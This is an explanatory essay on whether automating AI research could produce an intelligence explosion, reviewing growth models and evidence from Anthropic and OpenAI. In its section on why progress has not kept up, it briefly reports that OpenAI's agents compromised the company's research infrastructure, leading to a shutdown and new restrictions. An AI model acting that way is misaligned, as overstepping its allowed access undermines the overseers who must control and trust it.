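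The paper's second suggested method is to look at past improvements to NanoGPT training. If the improvements work independently of one another, different teams could have found them at the same time. If each one depends on those before it, researchers probably had to find them in order, and extra agents would have saved little time.

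## What would happen if AI systems did the research?

If AI systems took over all the research at a leading AI company, progress would probably jump at first, because the company would have far more researchers. Published models differ on what would happen next. In one calculation, AI software is improving ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. With a more typical value for one parameter, that takes three years. If the returns to research effort, r, are below 1, the initial speedup fades.

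### Ten times as fast in 17 months

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could support 2 million to 200 million AI researchers if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. If they cost 100 times as much, the central estimate would fall from 20 million to 200,000, still far more than the thousands of human researchers that leading companies employ.

With their lambda of 1.40 and beta of 1.01, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings of software quality. To turn this into a date, Chan and colleagues work out that each doubling takes 2^(1.01 − 1.40), or 76%, as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software halves the compute needed for training. Nine doublings then take:

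4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. The equation implies that infinitely many more doublings would follow in less than two months, so it must stop holding around then.

### How the result changes with lambda

The lambda of 1.40 is probably too high, because researchers usually duplicate some of one another's work. The speed of the acceleration depends on lambda minus beta, so two pairs of lambda and beta with the same r can give very different forecasts. The table shows the calculation with other values, including Forethought's lambda of 0.6.

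| Lambda | r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Software gain needed for a tenfold speed-up | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 76% | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1 | 1.39 | 82% | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.6 | 1.39 | 89% | about a million-fold | 37 months |
| 0.6 | 1.07 | 97% | about 3 × 10^25-fold | 13 years |

The last row uses Tadepalli's central estimate of r. At that value, progress still accelerates, but software would probably reach its limits long before progress was ten times as fast.

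Every time in the table is also proportional to the length of the first doubling. The 4.5-month figure is based on growth in training efficiency, which produces more capable systems rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that a gain in capability is worth the same as an equal gain in numbers, but call this assumption potentially questionable. If efficiency instead grows by 0.92 log points a year, Tadepalli's average, the first doubling takes nine months, so the 17 months become almost three years and the 37 months become about six years.

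### The first jump

The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the immediate effect of going from thousands of researchers to millions. The equation doesn't give a useful estimate of that effect. With lambda at 1.40, it implies that a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast on the first day.

Forethought estimates the jump separately, for its scenario of 30 AI systems per human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, with compute fixed. In a survey, five AI researchers expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought converts this to about 10 times for software alone, because it assumes software has supplied only half of recent progress.

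A simple formula gives a similar answer. Forethought assumes that labour accounts for half of software progress and compute for the other half, and that lambda is 0.6:

30 times as many researchers: 30^(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 2.8

30 times the thinking speed: 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5

combined: 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

Forethought estimates a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Five people's guesses are weak evidence, and the formula assumes that compute and labour can replace each other fairly easily. The jump would also be smaller if AI systems had made the easiest improvements before automation was complete.

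Chan and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue for a large jump. If today's companies had only a tenth as many researchers, AI progress would probably slow dramatically, so adding researchers should speed it up. But adding researchers may help less than losing them hurts, because a company that loses nine tenths of its staff has to drop some of its best projects, while one that adds millions of researchers has to find useful projects for all of them.

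### When people still do part of the work

Most models of this loop assume that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli asks what happens while some tasks still need people. He objects that the standard equation adds all researchers together, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

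In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and a shortfall in one is hard to make up with extra work on another. AI systems can do some of the tasks and people can do all of them. If AI becomes more efficient, the same chips supply more AI labour for the tasks it can already do. If it becomes more capable, it can do a larger share of the tasks.

Efficiency alone isn't enough because the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. Even with unlimited AI labour, research effort can't exceed:

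human effort × (1 / share of tasks that need people)^(1 / (1 − sigma))

Here sigma is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The last few tasks that AI can't do greatly limit research effort. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, research effort can reach about 6 times the human level if AI can do half of the tasks, about 370 times if it can do 90%, and about 130,000 times if it can do 99%.

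Capability alone isn't enough either. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more work, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

A software intelligence explosion therefore needs both kinds of improvement to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that must exceed 1. The ratio for efficiency is r, which he puts at 1.07.

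The ratio for capability is harder to measure because nobody has a public list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli infers it from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the longest task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. This time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or 1.93 log points a year, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. He then estimates how working hours are spread across short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. That corresponds to an exponent of 1.31:

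yearly shrinkage of the human share = 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 ≈ 1.16 log points

capability ratio = 1.16 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The 0.39 is 1 minus sigma, and 0.86 is the yearly growth in staff at the leading companies. The capability ratio looks well above 1, but the exponent of 1.31 is based on only 15 tasks, which took people between 4 and 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour gives an exponent of 0.52, which lowers the ratio to about 1.4.

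Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the input combinations that Tadepalli simulated. Only the capability ratio did in another 37%, only the efficiency ratio in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence. A more robust result is that the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of the combinations. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

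The model leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, and that need could make an explosion less likely. It also treats AI that outperforms the best people at a task, such as choosing which ideas to pursue, as only more efficient at it. If no number of ordinary researchers could match such judgement, the model understates the chance of an explosion.

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty (2026) model ideas differently in *An apple-picking model of AI R&D*. According to Tadepalli, they compare ideas to apples at different heights, and AI can pick all the apples up to a certain height. They assume that AI labour is abundant, so they ignore its efficiency.

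If AI made research labour abundant, it would soon find all the ideas within its abilities, and further progress would depend on how fast those abilities grew. The early gains from automation could then be a one-time jump, much like the 1998 release that made integer programming solvers ten times faster by using thirty years of neglected research. A forecaster who mistook the early gains for a new steady rate would overestimate later progress.

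### Help from other fields

Other sectors can help software sustain the acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector also makes researchers in other sectors more productive. Better chips, for instance, help software researchers, and better software helps chip designers. Higher output also pays for more research, for example when it is reinvested in machines that do research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

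A two-sector example shows why this lowers the bar. Suppose AI systems do all the research on both software and chips. The amount of AI labour is proportional to the quality of the software multiplied by the quality of the chips, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. On a steady path, each doubling of effort brings r doublings of each technology. Progress therefore accelerates if:

r for software + r for chips > 1

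With an r of 0.8, software progress alone would slow down, but an r of only 0.3 for chips would raise the sum of the two above 1. Historical estimates for chips are much higher, at about 5 for transistor counts and 3 for semiconductor industry productivity.

But the example assumes that a better chip design immediately improves all the chips in use. Chan and colleagues point out that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction that take years, whereas a company can start using better software almost at once. The combined loop is more likely to accelerate than the software loop alone, but it runs more slowly.

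In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite in the equations within six years. They also find that this can happen even if there are tasks AI can't yet do, provided that automation advances fast enough, which is similar to Tadepalli's condition on capability.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* ranks the loops in the same order. It puts the chance that each could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements rather than statistical estimates, and they don't cover how soon progress would accelerate.

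### How far software can improve

The idea production function sets no upper limit on how far a technology can improve, but software must have one. Unlike the limit for sorting by comparisons, the limit for AI has not been proved, so Forethought estimates it by comparing AI training with human learning.

It assumes that training the first AI able to automate research will take about 10^28 calculations. Estimates of what a human brain does in a lifetime of learning are around 10^24. Matching human learning would therefore make training 10,000 times more efficient, or between 100 and a million times, allowing for uncertainty. Forethought then lists ways in which AI training could become more efficient than human learning:

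| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data than a person takes in during a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Learning only what is relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
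| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these gains together gives a factor of between about 7,000 and 90 trillion. Forethought lowers the upper figure to 10 billion, partly because some of the gains may overlap. Including the gap between AI and human learning brings the total possible gain to between 10^6 and 10^16.

This is the most speculative number in the model. Most of the factors are guesses, and the largest comes from applying a formula for training language models to the brain, which may follow a different formula. The largest historical gain Forethought found is about a hundredfold over three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2. But Forethought notes that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a single tenfold gain.

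Software would start to slow down long before reaching these limits, because r falls steadily towards zero in Forethought's model. If r starts at r₀, it drops to 1 after:

share of the way to the limit = 1 − 1/r₀

If r starts at Forethought's median of 1.2, acceleration ends a sixth of the way to the limit, counted in doublings. For the range above, that is after a gain of 10 to about 460 times. If r starts at 2.4, acceleration lasts for 58% of the way. A higher starting r therefore makes the explosion both faster and longer.

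The value of r might not fall in a straight line. It could stay high until software was close to its limits, or drop early if the easiest ideas ran out first.

Forethought's simulation, with all its ranges combined, gives a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year and a 20% chance of ten. Because the simulation holds compute fixed and attributes half of recent progress to software, three years of overall progress would require six years' worth of software progress. Forethought describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

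Training data could impose an earlier limit. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. In programming and mathematics, AI systems already learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the results quickly. AI research also offers quick feedback, since an AI system can make a change and test whether it helped. In biology, feedback often requires slower, more expensive work in the real world. An explosion could therefore produce AI that is far better at AI research than at other sciences, at least for a time.

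### The time between rounds

The equations above treat progress as continuous, so each improvement immediately helps to find the next. In practice, AI systems must finish one round of improvements before using them in the next. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that whether growth can run away to infinity depends on it.

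Ord takes an example from a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AI systems do the research that keeps computers doubling in speed, and that they run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Speed would become infinite after four years. But if every round took at least a month, only a finite number of rounds could happen before any given date, each with a finite gain. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but speed would never become infinite. Speed might also stay finite even if rounds kept getting shorter with no minimum length. If the rounds took 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, their total length would grow without limit, so speed would not become infinite on any date.

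In Chan and colleagues' 17 months, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, but a large training run today can take three months or more. If the AI workforce instead improves only once every three months, when a new model is ready, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 27 months with the same lambda and beta. Software quality also no longer becomes infinite after 19 months.

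The delay matters more as progress speeds up. It slows progress only a little when a doubling takes longer than a round, but a great deal when several doublings would otherwise fit into one round.

Ord considers it plausible that growth would settle at a constant rate once the rounds could shrink no further, and later level off as AI approached its limits. Even that constant rate could be very high. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did before.

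Ord also argues that measurements over a limited period can't prove that growth will run away, because that depends on how the whole curve behaves. An r above 1 today is evidence that progress would accelerate for a while, but r could fall later, or the rounds could stop getting shorter.

### A burst that fades

An r below 1 rules out acceleration that sustains itself, but AI systems could still produce a large burst of progress. Take Forethought's median jump of 8 times and its assumption that software quality has recently doubled every three months. The first doubling after automation then takes about 11 days. Because of duplication and fixed compute, doubling the number of AI researchers in this model raises the speed of progress by only 23%, an exponent of 0.3. If r is 0.6, beta is 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5, and:

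growth rate of A = constant × A^(0.3 − 0.5)

Each doubling then takes about 15% longer than the one before. Software quality doubles about 12.6 times in the first year, 4.3 times in the second and 2.7 times in the third, compared with four times a year before automation. Progress slows to its old pace within 18 months and keeps slowing after that.

The burst lasts longer the closer r is to 1:

| r | Software gain before progress returns to its old pace | Time taken | Time the same gain would take at the old pace |
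|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100-fold | 7 months | 20 months |
| 0.6 | 33,000-fold | 18 months | 3.8 years |
| 0.8 | a trillion-fold | 4 years | 10 years |

The last row probably exaggerates, because a trillion-fold gain exceeds much of Forethought's range for the limit, and r would fall as software approached that limit. The model also holds compute fixed, so the slowdown would be milder if the company kept buying chips.

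The size of the burst depends mostly on the first jump. At the low end of Forethought's range, progress would become only twice as fast. With an r of 0.6, five doublings would then take about 10 months instead of 15, and afterward progress would drop below its old pace. A burst that small would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in AI progress. The jump could be this small if compute were hard to replace, or if few of the new researchers could usefully work at the same time.

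## What has automated research changed so far?

AI systems now do much of the daily work in the companies that build them, so 2025 and 2026 offer a first test of whether more research labour makes AI improve faster. In March 2026, researchers at Anthropic estimated that AI tools let them produce about four times as much, but Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has kept rising at close to its earlier rate. The idea production function predicts such a gap, because labour is only one input to research and ideas get harder to find. In a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research is still too weak to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger.

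### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on AI's role in their own research:

| Company | Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits before February 2025 | over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | 1 in 2024 (baseline) | 8 in the second quarter of 2026 |
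| Anthropic | Output with AI compared with no AI, median of 130 research staff | none given | about 4 times in March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Agents' running time per workday of human labour | under 1 workday before June 2026 | 3.1 workdays in mid-August 2026 |

The first three rows come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. The 80% is the share of lines of code entering production that the company can trace to Claude. Other software generated some of the remaining lines, so people typed less than 20%. Engineers still direct Claude and review the results. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

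Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but that estimate measures labour saved on neglected bugs rather than research progress.

Anthropic's 26% figure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or higher by August, and none had reached AL5.

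The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is a change in the share of tasks above a threshold, so Claude's contribution didn't necessarily grow 26-fold. That share can jump even when the underlying ability improves smoothly. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement would have brought them all to that level.

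OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices customers pay.

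The 3.1 workdays measure the agents' running time rather than their output. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

Nobody outside the companies has checked these figures, and AI systems did part of the measuring. Claude rated its own level of automation, and an AI classifier judged whether OpenAI's agents had succeeded. Staff estimates have problems too. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic expects the true gain in March to have been somewhat below fourfold.

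### What happened to the pace of progress

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year. If progress had sped up fourfold, as the researchers estimate their own output has, the index would be rising by more than 50 points a year.

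In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic similarly reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

Anthropic points out that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete, a common measure of progress, now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months before. But the faster trend goes back to 2023, and Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code until early 2025. Automated research therefore did not start the faster trend, though it may be helping to keep it going.

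Even if researchers really do produce four times as much, we shouldn't expect AI to improve four times as fast. Labour counts for only about a third of research effort in Ho and Whitfill's formula, so if compute stays the same:

effect on research effort = 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6 times

Output per researcher would have to rise eightfold to double research effort, so a fourfold gain for each researcher is consistent with Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling. If an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's time, OpenAI's figure of 3.1 extra workdays per human workday would multiply labour by 4.1 and research effort by 1.6, about the same as a fourfold gain would.

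The gain would also take time to appear in the index. Suppose AI raises research effort 1.6-fold over a single year, on top of the combined growth in staff and compute of 1.15 log points a year, and r is 0.80, the value for this measure of effort. Software efficiency, which had been growing by 0.92 log points a year, would grow about 17% faster that year. If software supplies about half of all progress, the index would rise by about 15 points instead of 14. That difference is too small to detect from a handful of new models. The steady slope therefore rules out progress speeding up in proportion to the extra labour, but not a moderate speed-up.

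### Why one task can leap ahead

The most striking improvement in Anthropic's report is on a test the company gives every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

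On a logarithmic scale, the rise from 3 to 52 equals about three years of average progress in AI software, and it took eleven months. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training, because the gain depends on how much waste the starting code contains. Experts have presumably already spent years working on the companies' most important training code.

The rest of the explanation is that a training run has many parts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a simple case in which the compute costs of two necessary processes add up:

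1 / overall efficiency = 1 / efficiency of part one + 1 / efficiency of part two

Suppose two parts of a process each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 52 times more efficient. Total compute falls to 0.5 + 0.5/52, or about 51% of the original, so the whole process becomes about twice as efficient. Another 52-fold improvement to the same part would raise overall efficiency by only about 2%. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute rather than time. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves half of the best possible speed, research can at most double it.

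AI also does best where software can check the result. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in making models cheaper to run, which is easy to verify, than in designing new types of model, which is hard to verify. They call the resulting pattern a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up while AI improves the parts it can, then slows as the other parts account for more of the cost.

A second experiment at Anthropic had a similar outcome. Researchers had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute. But people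 had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. In November 2025 the best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 the figure was 64%. This sample favours the models because the researcher had chosen poorly in every case. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time, so a researcher who always followed their suggestions would often do worse.

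The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, reduces the question to three quantities: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The training-code test measures only AI's productivity, and only on a single task.

### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their technical definitions because people use it for anything from a small feedback effect to full automation. They ask instead whether progress is a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI would keep speeding up its own improvement without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They split this feedback loop into three links and look for the elasticity of each.

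| Link | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort to software | The returns to research effort, r | about 1 |
| Software to capability | Points on Epoch AI's index gained per log point of software efficiency | about 6.5 |
| Capability to research effort | Extra research effort per point on the index | almost no data |

The loop sustains itself if the product of the three is greater than 1. An improvement in software then comes back, after one trip around the loop, as an even larger improvement. Since the third number is unknown, they calculate how large it would have to be:

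1 × 6.5 × extra effort per point > 1, so extra effort per point > 0.15

Each point on the index would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To compare this with experience, they use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, and assume that AI gave engineers little or no help in February 2025. Between then and the release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points:

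4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% a point

In logarithms this is 0.087, which makes the product of the three links about 0.56. Progress at that level would not accelerate without outside help, but the loop would still amplify what people and chips contribute. Each 1% improvement in software would eventually bring another 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, bringing the total to about 2.3%.

The fourfold figure probably makes the loop look too strong, because it describes people's output and research also needs compute. If labour makes up a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort by only about 3% per point, and the product of the links falls to about 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they cite a METR survey of technical workers that found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

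However, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last nine points, each point would have been worth about 15%, which is the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is rising, as the benefit did between past generations of models. Chan and colleagues also think the gains have not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

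The other two numbers could also be wrong. The estimate of 6.5 comes from comparing index scores with training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as more compute does. The retraining experiments on language models cast doubt on that assumption. The value of 1 for r comes from assuming that software efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. But according to OpenAI, the share of its research compute that goes to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. If research effort is growing faster than the growth in staff and chips suggests, r is lower and the threshold is higher. An r of 0.8 would raise the threshold from 15% to 19% per point.

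In a research note for METR, two of the co-authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They see several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, where each change is easy to check, but not much better at work that has no clear score. The index of capabilities and the economy could then keep growing at their old pace while AI software improved faster and faster.

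### Why progress has not kept up

One explanation is falling returns. Staff numbers at the leading companies more than double every year, and AI now adds to that labour, yet the index rises at a nearly constant rate. Each hour of research, by a person or an agent, must therefore be producing less progress than before. A positive beta implies this decline, which was already happening before agents arrived.

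In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that using more agents will also create more waste. A researcher who moves from writing code by hand to running three or four agents gains a great deal. Some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert also warns, as Trammell does, that similar agents tend to propose similar solutions. He expects AI to become central to its own development, but he expects its progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

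Lambert also doubts that scores on narrow targets carry over to better products. He writes that in the later stages of training, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, and that the best researchers are the ones who can make many ideas work together. He bases this on experience building models rather than on measurements. His argument explains why a steady slope would be unsurprising, but it doesn't show that the slope will stay steady.

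Anthropic and OpenAI accept part of this argument. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck because people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it, and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. OpenAI writes that the overall pace of progress probably won't match the growth in agent use, and that compute may become a more important constraint as others ease. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but its stock of compute had also grown, so the company's data aren't enough to tell whether agents or compute caused the increase.

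Anthropic disagrees with Lambert about how much the remaining human work matters. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. Breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart. Even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, people could spend nearly all of their time choosing them and oversee much more work than before. Companies would move faster, but the number of people who can choose directions would still limit the total amount of research, so progress could settle at a higher speed without accelerating further.

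Automated research may also be too recent to have accelerated progress. At OpenAI, agents' combined running time overtook human working time only after the start of June 2026, and Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research in February. Much of the work behind a model released in September came before these changes. Safety incidents also interrupted research. After discovering in July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the system it used for training and brought it back with new restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. If these delays explain why progress has not accelerated, models released in 2027 should improve faster than the earlier trend.

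The measurements could also be wrong. The labour figures probably overstate how much useful work AI does, and capability scores may miss cheaper or more reliable models that don't raise the best score. The companies also have reasons both to talk up their progress and to play it down. Reports of rapid automation can attract investors, but *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown at the same time as OpenAI published its figures.

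### What the companies could publish

Most of the numbers that would separate these explanations exist only inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues list what they could release without giving much away:

- **Spending:** how much of the research budget goes to staff, experiments and running AI agents, and how each share changes. No public data exist on the cost of the agents.
- **Efficiency:** how much compute recent models took to train. Outside estimates have been uncertain since 2024, which makes the growth of software efficiency uncertain too.
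- **Staff:** separate counts of researchers and engineers, instead of total headcount.
- **Contribution:** the share of technical advances that came from AI, which is closer to research progress than lines of code.

The best evidence would come from experiments inside AI companies. A company could randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but using AI agents in place of the extra people would make it cheaper. Another experiment could give some researchers a more capable model than others and compare their output, which would directly estimate how much better models speed up research.

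The cheapest approach would be to survey research managers about how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If extra researchers alone would add little but doubling both would nearly double the pace, compute is the bottleneck, and automating more labour will help little until the companies get more chips. If even doubling both would add little, the limit is how much research a company can usefully do at once.
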